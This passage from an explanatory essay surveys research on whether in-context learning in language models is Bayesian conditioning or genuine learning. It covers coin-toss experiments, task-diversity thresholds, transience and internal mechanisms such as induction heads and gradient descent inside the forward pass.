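*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) applies the identity to language models. The Stanford AI Lab post, which draws on that paper, calls the hidden task a "concept", meaning the statistics of a whole document, such as its vocabulary, its format and how its parts relate. News articles labeled by topic are one example. The theory assumes that each training document comes from a randomly chosen concept and that the model fits the training distribution exactly. To predict the later parts of a document, the model then has to infer the concept from the earlier parts. It makes the same inference from a prompt with worked examples, where each example adds evidence about the concept they share.

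In a prompt, however, a sentence about American football might follow one about a Finnish company's revenue, which rarely happens in ordinary text. Xie and colleagues treat these joins as noise and the examples as signal. The signal measures how easily the prompt distinguishes its own concept from the others. In a simplified setting, they prove that if the signal exceeds the noise, the model's answer becomes correct as the number of examples grows without limit.

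They also built GINC, an artificial training set with hidden concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, showed in-context learning, which suggests that the structure of the data mattered more than the type of network. According to the post, further experiments showed that the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. This is good evidence that conditioning can produce in-context learning, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3's version arises the same way, since no real model fits its training distribution exactly.

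The theory looks like a much larger version of the nine-coin model, with the list supplied by training. The post adds that if a concept combines several hidden variables, such as a format and a meaning, the model can infer a combination that never occurred in training. A hundred formats and a hundred meanings make 10,000 combinations, and the training text might contain only a small share of them. So the list can be much longer than the set of tasks the model has seen, and it is hard to say whether an unfamiliar combination counts as a known task.

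In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this to its limit by putting every computable pattern on the list. His method, Solomonoff induction, considers all the programs that a universal computer can run and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The probability of a sequence x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over the programs q whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely extend another one already counted. To predict, one divides the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of the sequence so far, as with any conditional model.

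The earlier bound on the penalty for ignorance applies here too. If a program of L bits can calculate the true probabilities, the method's total extra penalty is at most about L bits, even over an endless sequence. For a pattern that takes 10,000 bits to describe, that is at most about 10,000 bits. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there is no general way to determine which programs will eventually print the observed sequence. Still, the method is a universal learner that only conditions on data. Demski's phrase "a very good conditional model" therefore can't mark the lower end of his spectrum unless it means a model with a narrow prior.

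### What is left to tell them apart

One remaining difference is the breadth of the prior. The nine-coin model and the counting rule are both conditional models whose answers improve with examples, but they behave differently on a coin of bias 0.65, which is not on the nine-coin model's list. An experimenter who tests only coins from the list will find that both learn well, with the nine-coin model slightly ahead. Researchers can't read a language model's prior directly, so they have to infer it from the model's behavior on tasks that differ from the training data in known ways.

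Two systems with identical forecasts can also differ enormously in how much they store. A lookup table like the one for the weather needs 2ⁿ entries to cover n tosses, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 tosses. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights held one entry, the network could cover at most 37 tosses. The table would also have no sensible entry for a history that never came up in training. The counting rule needs only two running totals for a history of any length.

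So if a network of ordinary size forecasts well after fresh sequences of 100 tosses, it can't be using a table of histories. This refutes the crudest version of the claim that language models only memorize. It doesn't show whether the network uses the counting rule or the nine-coin model, because the nine-coin model also needs just two totals, plus its nine stored biases. Storing tasks takes much less space than storing histories. It takes a lot of space only when there are very many tasks, because a million unrelated tasks need a million descriptions. If the tasks share a structure, one general rule may take less space than the list.

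Computation is also a constraint, because the identity requires a sum over every possible task and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token. It may have to use a shortcut whose forecasts nearly match the exact sum on familiar data but differ considerably elsewhere. The identity applies only to a perfect predictor, so we can't use it to work out how an imperfect one will go wrong.

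### Can a full history replace a memory?

A limit on computation was also at the center of the dispute about recurrence in the comments on Demski's essay. One commenter argued that there is no real difference between having a memory and having the full history. A recurrent network calculates each state from the previous state and the newest input:

sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Substituting the same formula for sₜ₋₁, then for sₜ₋₂ and so on, turns sₜ into a function of the inputs x₁ to xₜ alone. A transformer with access to all the inputs and enough layers could therefore recompute sₜ. If anything, the recurrent network is at a disadvantage, because its fixed-size state has to discard some of a long history.

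Another commenter replied that this is true only with unlimited computation, and offered the game with the scrambled secret number as a counterexample. The number is scrambled with a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. An opponent tries to guess the secret number z, so the player does best to choose it at random.

If z had 256 bits, a transformer that saw only f(z) might have to try up to 2^256 candidates to recover it. The substitution argument fails because z was chosen privately at random and isn't a function of anything in the visible history.

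Adding random bits to the input fixes the argument, because z then depends on bits the transformer receives. The commenter who proposed the game pointed out that the same trick lets a transformer simulate any recurrent network that uses randomness. The opposing commenter noted that recurrent networks are usually deterministic, and deterministic ones don't have this problem.

The repaired argument still assumes that the transformer has enough layers, which may not be true of a real one. A recurrent network computes another step for every token, so its state can depend on a very long chain of steps, while a transformer's depth stays the same however long the text gets. Another commenter noted that, in practice, a recurrent network controls what goes into its own memory, whereas other people wrote much of the history that GPT-3 reads. A model that writes working notes into its own context regains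 some of that control.

### Do language models update like a coherent Bayesian?

Falck and colleagues turned the theory into a test. They ask the reader to imagine a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A language model reads these results and forecasts the next patient's. Then it makes up results for some further patients, adds them to the context, and forecasts again. The invented patients carry no new information, so averaged over many rounds of invention, the forecast should stay where it was:

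p(xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k

A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, and exchangeable predictions must be martingales. If a model's forecasts drift on average as its own samples are added to its context, they can't come from a fixed prior over tasks with independent examples.

In the simplest experiment, the models read 50 coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and continued the sequence. Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more common over the next 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a made-up medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank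 too slowly as data accumulated, and that GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which seems right for the exact hypothesis. But they recognized that small errors add up in long continuations, which was one reason they concentrated on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. A model trained on human text might also reasonably predict that the pattern in a list of tosses will change partway through. It would then fail the test because it was conditioning on a broader range of possibilities than coins with a fixed bias.

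Passing the martingale test would not prove much either. Under the recency rule, an estimate e rises to e + α(1 − e) with probability e and falls to e − αe with probability 1 − e. The expected new estimate is e, so the rule satisfies the martingale property even though it depends on the order of the data and does not come from a prior over fixed coins.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied that the test measures the wrong thing. They accept that transformers give different forecasts when the same examples come in a different order, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. But the training penalty depends only on the forecasts a model actually makes, so they compare the penalty for those forecasts with a Bayesian's. After 256 random binary symbols, the extra penalty was 0.020 bits per prediction for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion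 weights and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion, while the expected penalty for predicting a fair coin toss at even odds is 1 bit. Chlon and colleagues had mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' probabilities, which protects against very large penalties.

They acknowledge that nearly any sensible rule will agree with a Bayesian after 256 observations, so they also looked at shorter contexts. After four symbols, both models were clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency of each symbol. Raw frequency is a weak baseline, though, because it gives probability zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The models were about equally close to the add-one counting rule, which is itself Bayesian. These results support little more than the claim that the models smooth their estimates sensibly.

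The same researchers traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that marks where each token stands. Small transformers trained without it gave the same forecast for every order, up to rounding error. With positional encoding, the penalty for the worst order they sampled was less than 0.01 bits per toss above the Bayesian rule's. Order can matter more in practical use, so approximating the Bayesian rule well on coin tosses does not guarantee the same on ordinary text. When language models answered questions from unordered pieces of evidence, averaging over different orders reduced the penalty per token by 0.104 for Qwen2.5 and by about 0.01 for Llama 3.1, in natural logs.

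Other coin experiments give a more mixed picture of the updating. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favored heads before seeing any tosses. Most models without instruction training kept their probability of heads at around 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias, but a sequence of actual tosses did change it. Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 tosses, and fitted a Bayesian rule that multiplies the weight of old evidence by a factor γ at each step, so old evidence keeps its full weight when γ is 1.

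The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. Since the total weight of the evidence approaches 1/(1 − γ), these values correspond to memories of roughly eight and two tosses. Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayesian forecasts to poor priors rather than faulty updating. A memory of two tosses is hard to explain that way unless the prior gives high probability to coins that keep changing. If such priors are allowed, almost any pattern of forgetting can count as Bayesian, so calling a model Bayesian explains very little.

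Scale does not clearly fix this. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, up to 100 tosses of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared their forecasts with those of the add-one counting rule. The larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts often moved toward 0 or 1 when the rule's stayed well away from both. The smaller models' forecasts tended to stay too close to the middle. All seven models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the result is better evidence of the direction of change in those families than of how current models behave.

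Samanta and colleagues also examined the two sides of the identity separately. Their models read a series of film ratings from one of four types of user, then estimated the user's type and forecast a rating for another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating forecasts did not reliably improve to match. Telling a model to assume the type it had found most likely sometimes helped. *Latent Coherence* (2026) addresses the same question for frontier models, and cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. If a model's stated beliefs about the task don't match its predictions, asking it which tasks it considers possible is a poor way to find its prior. Researchers instead have to vary the tasks and see where the predictions stop improving.

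## When does a network memorize its training tasks, and when does it learn new ones?

Nobody knows how many tasks a language model's training text contains, or how closely a given test resembles any of them. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial datasets with a known number of tasks, then test the networks on those tasks and on new ones. The networks memorize the training tasks when there are few of them, but learn a procedure that also works on new tasks when there are enough. Longer training can then make them lose the ability to do new tasks.

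### Thousands of scrambled digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. Kirsch and colleagues turned it into thousands of tasks by scrambling it. For each task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, then changed every labeled image in the same way:

(x, y) → (Ax, ρ(y))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values. Multiplying by A mixes the pixels until a person would see only noise, although two similar sevens still give similar results. Knowing what a seven looks like under one scrambling doesn't tell you what it looks like under another, or which label it has there. A transformer read 100 labeled images from a single task and predicted each label from the images and labels before it.

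For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time, without any examples. The number of tasks these could handle grew in proportion to their size, as we would expect if each task takes up its own share of the weights. But transformers that were large enough and trained on enough tasks (at least 2¹³, or 8,192) could handle a seemingly unlimited number of scramblings, including new ones.

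Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose between the start and the end of a sequence, and found three phases as they added training tasks:

- Task memorization: accuracy on the training tasks is high from the first image, so the examples add nothing.
- Task identification: accuracy rises during the sequence, but only on tasks from the training set.
- General learning: accuracy also rises on new scramblings, and even on scrambled pictures of clothing from another collection, Fashion-MNIST.

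The middle phase matters most for interpreting language models, because tests on the training tasks alone can't distinguish it from general learning.

### How general was the general learner?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 100th image, after 99 labeled examples. Guessing would give 10%. The transformer, VSML and the LSTM had trained only on scrambled MNIST digits.

| Test images | Transformer | VSML | Gradient descent | LSTM |
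|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 25.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2 | 68.5 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4 | 54.7 | 37.9 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR10 (color photographs) | 19.4 | 24.1 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6 | 17.5 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Random images and labels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 58.7 |

The transformer's 62% on clothing, against 51% for gradient descent, is impressive for a network that had seen only digits, but the gradient descent baseline was weak. It had no hidden layers and made one update per example, whereas an engineer with only 99 images would go through them many times. The perfect score on random images is also less impressive than it seems, because that test has just ten different images. By the hundredth item, the network has almost certainly seen the right answer and only needs to look it up.

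The transformer did poorly on color photographs, as did every other method. Learning to classify photographs from 99 examples is hard without prior knowledge of what photographs look like. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network already trained on a large photograph collection, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45%, even though the in-context learner had trained only on digits. So a low score on an unfamiliar task can come from a lack of background knowledge rather than of general learning ability. Demski found GPT-3's Harry Potter parody hard to classify because of the same ambiguity.

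VSML, an earlier system by Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, did slightly better than the transformer because many small parts of its network share weights, which favors general rules. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) places such methods on a continuum from those with a lot of built-in structure to those that rely on the training data. The transformer is at the data end, so its success shows that varied data can largely replace hand-designed structure.

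The LSTM's poor results seem to come from its small memory. Kirsch and colleagues compared several designs and found that memory, meaning how much information a network can carry from the examples to its answer, predicted performance better than the number of weights did. A transformer has much more memory because it keeps intermediate results for every token in every layer.

### Two ideal predictors

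With scrambled digits, nobody can write down the best possible answer, so it is difficult to say exactly what a network has learned. Linear regression is easier to analyze. Each task has a hidden list of coefficients w, and each example pairs an input x with an output y = w·x + noise. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on such tasks and varied how many different w the training data contained. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe that result and extend it, using two ideal predictors:

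M(next | context) = Σ p(w | context) f_w(next | context), summed over the D training tasks

G(next | context) = ∫ p(w | context) f_w(next | context) dw, over the whole family of tasks

Here f_w is the forecast of someone who knows the task is w. Both formulas average over tasks, as the posterior predictive identity requires, and differ only in the prior. The prior for M, the memorizing predictor, covers only the training tasks, while the prior for G, the generalizing predictor, covers the wider family of tasks they came from.

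Suppose x is a single number, the only training tasks have slopes of −1 and 2, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has a slope of 1, and the context contains the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). A slope of 2 fits these points badly, but it fits them better than −1 by a factor of e³⁰, so M predicts 6 for x = 3. If slopes in the wider family follow a standard bell curve, G estimates the slope by a standard method called ridge regression:

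w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 5 / 5.25 = 0.95

It therefore predicts 2.86, close to the correct answer of 3.

Raventós and colleagues found a task-diversity threshold, a critical number of training tasks. Their transformers' answers matched the memorizing predictor below this threshold and ridge regression above it. The researchers called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because the memorizing predictor is the best Bayesian predictor for the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a different prior, so the useful question is which assumptions make a network's behavior ideal.

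### Three settings and one measure

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers in three settings. In the first, Balls & Urns, each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The generalizing predictor, G, is the counting rule extended from two outcomes to many. The second setting is linear regression. In the third, the training set consists of items labeled 0 or 1. The network reads noisy copies of some items with their labels, then has to label one of those items when it appears again. The memorizing predictor, M, can use the label from training, whereas G has to get it from the matching item in the context.

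They needed a single number for where a network stands between the two predictors. If h is the network and d is a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, the relative distance is

d_rel = ½ × (1 + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M))

This number is 0 for a network that predicts exactly like G and 1 for one that predicts exactly like M. If the predictors are 1 unit apart and the network is 0.25 from G and 0.75 from M, the result is 0.25. A network equally far from both gets 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so the number is meaningful only if the network lies between them. Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances, and find that one of the predictors explains the network's behavior well except near the boundary between them. They leave out the very early stage of training, when other descriptions fit better, such as always giving the average answer.

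In all three settings, adding tasks while holding the amount of training fixed moved the networks from M toward G. This shift is the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training caused networks that started out close to G to end up close to M.

### Why longer training can undo general learning

Transience is the loss of an in-context ability with further training. A 2023 paper by Aaditya Singh and colleagues popularized the term. In that paper, as Wurgaft and colleagues describe it, a network first learned to classify an item by copying the label of a matching item in its context, then lost this ability with enough further training. Other researchers, including Singh and colleagues in a 2025 follow-up, attribute such changes to competition between mechanisms inside the network. But transience also occurs in Balls & Urns, where the one-layer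 transformers never form the copying mechanism, so the decline of that mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

Wurgaft and colleagues offer a more general one. They treat training as if it were gradually weighing the evidence for M against the evidence for G, with a handicap for whichever is more complex. After N training sequences drawn from D tasks, the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of M is

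η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex M is than G, on a scale that depends on a fitted exponent β. True complexity is uncomputable, so the researchers estimated it by compressing each predictor's code and data with several standard methods and taking the smallest file size. M's file must describe every training task, so it grows with D, while G's does not. The constant γ sets how quickly evidence accumulates, and α accounts for networks learning less from each example as training goes on. If α were 0.5, four times as many sequences would give twice as much evidence.

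The network's forecast should then be a weighted average:

forecast = σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G, where σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

At η = −3 the memorizing predictor, M, has 5% of the weight, at 0 it has half, and at 3 it has 95%. Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the simpler predictor, G, has more weight. But M nearly always has lower loss on the training tasks, and this advantage accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. In this account, general learning is therefore temporary, because it is a simpler approximation to what the training objective rewards.

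The crossover comes when η is zero, which gives

N* = [ΔK / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch from G to M in two ways. M becomes more complex, and its advantage in loss shrinks because a longer list of tasks covers the family more densely. For example, with a thousand coins of evenly spaced biases instead of nine, a forecaster would gain almost nothing from knowing the list. The time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and if M and G come to make nearly the same predictions, it can become too long for anyone to train past. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their networks move slowly toward M even with many tasks. This contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold more training only brings a network closer to G. The newer results suggest that the threshold depends partly on when the experimenter stopped training.

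The rule fits very well for one so simple. The researchers fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs under some training conditions, then predicted the outputs under others. Across 72 maps with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the average R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for Balls & Urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The rule's weight on M also correlated at 0.98 or better with the relative distance, which the researchers had not used in the fitting.

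The rule predicts outputs only on sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave its extension to new tasks for later work. File size only roughly measures how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and the exponent β can absorb much of the error. In the experiment on crossover times, the last two crossovers came later than predicted. Still, the researchers note that two other groups, starting from different assumptions, also arrived at a tradeoff between loss and complexity, so the general idea does not depend on this formula.

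The rule also complicates the idea that size favors generality. Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted β fell as width increased, as if complexity were penalized less. Kirsch and colleagues, however, had found that transformers needed to be large before they could generalize at all. The results are compatible if a network needs a certain size to carry out the general procedure, and capacity beyond that makes it easier to memorize a list of tasks. Learning to classify scrambled images probably takes much more capacity than counting balls, which takes very little.

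### A crossover calculated in advance

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the timing from the data alone, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit their constants to trained networks. They analyze the Balls & Urns setting as a collection of N training documents of T words each. The words in a document all come independently from one of D topics, and each topic is a random distribution over K words.

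M has to learn D distributions with K − 1 free probabilities each. In statistics, estimating parameters from data typically costs half a unit of log loss per parameter, spread over the number of observations. Applied to the training set, this gives an extra loss per word of

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

Cagnetta and Christensen prove that no learner can beat this on average once the training set is large. Memorizing the topics therefore requires the number of training words, NT, to be much larger than DK.

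G is the add-one rule. A word that has appeared C times in the first t words gets a probability of (C + 1)/(t + K). Up to a scaling factor this is a linear function of the word counts, and a general linear function from K counts to K probabilities has about K² coefficients. A network that had to estimate them from the data would pay an extra loss of about K²/(2NT) per word, which doesn't depend on the number of topics. The rule becomes worthwhile once this cost is smaller than g, the average loss per word that it saves compared with giving every word the same probability. That happens at roughly

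N = K² / (2Tg)

One experiment used 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, which makes g about 0.23, so the add-one rule should start to help after about 17 documents. The scale for memorizing the topics is DK/T, or 128 documents. With ten times as many topics it would be 1,280 documents, while the add-one rule would still need about 17. The general solution comes first only if D is well above K/(2g), which is about 70 topics here. The theory therefore predicts a task-diversity threshold. These numbers are rough scales, not exact turning points. Full memorization takes many times more than 128 documents, because a set that small can't include all 512 topics.

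To check the theory, Cagnetta and Christensen trained single-block transformers with up to about 3 million weights, averaging each result over four runs. When they plotted the loss on the training topics against NT/(DK), the curves for different vocabularies, numbers of topics and document lengths overlapped. The remaining loss shrank at the predicted rate. On new topics, the loss first fell at a scale that did not depend on D, then rose steeply as NT approached DK. The comparison used no fitted constants, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a close fit with three adjustable constants would be, but it covers only one kind of task.

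Memorizing the training tasks can make a network's predictions worse on new ones. With a 64-word vocabulary and only 32 training topics, the transformer predicted words from new topics worse than if it had given every word the same probability. It had too few topics to approximate a new one well by mixing them, so it confidently predicted the wrong words.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the training set grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. This holds for a fixed list of topics. If the number of topics grew in proportion to the number of documents, NT/(DK) would stay the same and the crossover might never come. They also object to the word "memorizing", because their networks store the D topics rather than the N documents and can predict new documents on those topics well. This is a form of generalization, but it doesn't extend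 to new topics.

Cagnetta and Christensen found that the crossover grows in proportion to the number of topics, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that it grows faster. The two results are compatible because the groups measured different things. Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size of a fixed training set and, for each size, kept the network from the best point in its training. Wurgaft and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training and counted how many a network had processed. Real training uses its data less and less efficiently, which would lengthen the time needed for longer lists of topics.

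### What is gradual and what is abrupt?

Demski's forecast is more plausible if training can reach general learning through a series of small improvements. Training did not always do this in the experiments with scrambled images. On 65,536 tasks made from the clothing pictures, the transformer's loss hardly changed for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. During the flat period, the network picked up slight biases in its training data and got worse at new tasks.

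But the flat period depended on the data. Kirsch and colleagues removed it by using the same label order for a fraction of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize. The network then moved smoothly from memorizing to general learning. They suspect that natural data, including language, contain many such easy tasks. If so, ordinary text may provide the intermediate steps that a uniform set of scrambled tasks lacks, but they did not test this on text.

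The final outcome could also change abruptly as the number of tasks grew. Kirsch and colleagues trained on the digits 32 times for each number of tasks, with different random starting points. Nearly every run ended up either memorizing or generalizing, with few in between. Some runs began to generalize at around 6,000 tasks, and with more tasks all of them did. Near that boundary, adding tasks mainly made a run more likely to generalize. The change was noticeably smoother with the clothing pictures.

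In the settings used by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks' outputs shift continuously from G to M, although most of the shift happens in a narrow range around the crossover. Theoretical work by Yue Lu and colleagues on a simplified transformer describes the change with task diversity as a second-order phase transition, in which behavior changes continuously but its rate of change jumps.

Even a continuous shift would only partly support the idea of a spectrum of generality. The coin of bias 0.65, for example, is missing from the nine-coin model's list. After 6,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, that model forecasts 0.601 and the counting rule forecasts 0.650, so a network that weighted them equally would forecast about 0.626. More tosses would bring it no closer to 0.65, because training has already fixed the weights. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two predictors would by then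 rely almost completely on the counting rule, because the tosses would favor it by a factor of about e⁵¹. So although the network's forecast is halfway between the other two, it isn't what we would expect from a learner with a moderately broad prior.

The three phases found by Kirsch and colleagues look more like the spectrum Demski had in mind, since each covers more tasks than the one before. The networks moved from one phase to the next mainly because their training data contained more tasks. Training for longer on a fixed set of tasks can move a network back toward memorizing those tasks, so more training alone is not enough to make step 4 of Demski's argument true.

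### What the toy settings leave out

In most of these experiments, a "new" task comes from the same family as the training tasks. A network that learns to estimate the contents of any urn can handle urns it wasn't trained on, but it would fail if each ball's color depended on the previous ball's. This generality is much weaker than Demski's, which requires learning to carry over to very different regularities. The tests on other image collections go further, but they are still ten-way classification problems with 99 examples.

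The settings also make the choice between memorizing and generalizing unusually clear-cut. Wurgaft and colleagues used tasks where two predictors explain nearly all of the network's behavior. They mention that some of the same researchers had found four predictors in related experiments on sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. A language model could combine many partial strategies, some general and some narrow, and a single relative distance would capture little of its behavior.

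It is also unclear what D would be for ordinary text. The artificial tasks are separate, equally common and easy to count. Tasks in text overlap, and a few are extremely common while many others appear only once or twice. Translating French recipes could count as its own task, as part of translating French, or as part of translation in general, and each choice gives a different D. A network might also memorize the common tasks but use general procedures for the rare ones. We therefore can't use a task-diversity threshold measured on urns or digits to calculate how much text a language model would need to learn general procedures.

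## Can the two be told apart by looking inside the network?

Researchers can also look for learning in the network's computation, without counting the tasks in the training data. In small transformers, they have found one mechanism that estimates a rule from the context and another that works out which stored rule applies. These mechanisms overlap even in small transformers, and the evidence from language models is much less complete.

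### What an internal account has to show

Two different calculations can give the same answers on every test anyone has run. Suppose a network reads the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and answers 3 for x = 3. It might have fitted a line with a formula, improved an initial guess in several steps, or picked the closest slope from a stored list. An experimenter can rule out the list by testing slopes that aren't on it, but this requires some idea of what the list contains, which is hard to get for a language model. Behavioral tests can't distinguish the formula from a long series of improvements that ends at the same line. This difference may matter for the last step of Demski's argument, from learners to optimizers.

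To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers have to find where it holds the quantities the algorithm needs. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, since later layers may not use it. Researchers therefore also use activation patching, in which they copy activations from one prompt into the network while it processes another, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network runs the proposed algorithm. To decide between learning and conditioning, they would also need to know whether the rule the network applies was already in the weights.

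### Copying what came next last time

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads carry information between positions. The current position produces a query, and every position up to and including it produces a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current position's stream. A feedforward block, usually called an MLP, then transforms each position's numbers separately.

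In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described a mechanism called the induction head, which they identified in small transformers and thought was probably at work in larger language models too. It takes two layers. Suppose the context is

A B C A B A C A

and the network has to predict the next letter. In the first layer, each position copies the letter before it into a spare part of its own stream, so the B in second place now also carries the information that an A came before it. In the second layer, the final A produces a query that matches every position whose preceding letter was A. There are three, holding B, B and C. The head averages them, which gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3.

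The head's weights don't encode which letter tends to follow which, so the same head works on a sequence with completely different letter patterns. The head is a learning algorithm by Kirsch and colleagues' definition, because its estimates improve as the context grows. But it can learn only one kind of regularity, so Demski would hardly call a network with nothing else in it a mesa-learner.

An induction head also looks hard for gradient descent to find, because copying the previous letter is useless unless a later layer uses the copy, and the later layer has nothing to match until the copies exist. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, worked out how training overcomes this in a simplified two-layer transformer. They describe the head with two numbers, δ for how strongly the first layer favors the preceding position and β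 for how strongly the second layer favors matching positions. With both at zero, the network averages the whole context, which in the example gives A a probability of 1/2. If δ is very large and β is 3, each matching position gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of any other, and the three matches together get 92% of the weight.

A rough calculation suggests that near zero the benefit depends on the product βδ, so a small change in either number alone would do nothing. A more careful calculation shows that each has a slight benefit by itself. For example, in these random sequences a symbol is a little more likely than usual to reappear after two steps, so attending to the preceding symbol helps slightly. These small benefits slowly increase both numbers until the loss suddenly drops. When the researchers removed the two-step pattern from the data, δ grew with the square of training time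 instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted.

A mechanism can therefore form through tiny improvements even when its parts depend on each other and the loss seems to fall suddenly. This slightly helps Demski's argument by weakening the worry that gradient descent can't find such mechanisms. But Gibson and colleagues describe the direction of the nudges as fortuitous, and a more general learner might not have the same luck.

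### Gradient descent while reading

Also in 2022, two groups led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald showed that a transformer could, in principle, train a small model inside its own activations during a forward pass, which is a single run of the calculation from input to output.

The derivation is short for linear regression. The inner model predicts w·x, and its average squared error on the examples in the context is

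L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, and gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from w. Starting at w = 0, one step gives

w₁ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for the query x′ is

w₁·x′ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x′)

An attention head computes exactly this if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x′, its values are the yᵢ, and it weights each value by the product of the query and that value's key. (Standard transformers apply a softmax function to these products first.) For the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), with η = 0.2, one step gives a slope of 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5 at x = 3. Further steps give predictions of 2.25, then 2.63, approaching 3.

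The slope is never stored in the weights, and in the one-step version the head doesn't have to calculate it. The last formula can also be understood without reference to learning, since the head compares the query with each example and adds up the answers in proportion to the similarity. So both of Demski's descriptions still fit this layer, even when it is completely specified.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that the groups disagreed about larger networks. Akyürek's group found behavior like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like the exact least-squares solution. Von Oswald's group thought that larger transformers still used gradient descent, but on transformed data.

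### Does it happen in language models?

Shen and colleagues doubted that either result applied to real language models. A proof that some weights would make a transformer carry out gradient descent doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The networks in those experiments had also trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, laid out as a string of input-output pairs, which is not how language models are trained.

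They compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. This comparison proves little, because a network can do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, which fills the matrices with nonzero numbers. Their better point is that the factor η/N is a fixed weight in von Oswald's construction, yet it has to change with the number of examples.

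The order of the examples poses a more serious problem. A gradient step on the average loss is the same in any order, but LLaMA's output probabilities varied when the same eight examples appeared in its prompt in ten different orders. Order does matter if the model is updated after each example, but when Shen and colleagues trained LLaMA that way, its output probabilities varied considerably less than they did with reordered prompts.

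They also fine-tuned LLaMA by gradient descent on the examples from a prompt, then compared it with the original model reading those examples. In most of their tests the fine-tuned version did worse, and the two disagreed about which next tokens were likely. On AGNews, a collection of news articles to sort by topic, fine-tuning got 42% of answers right with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

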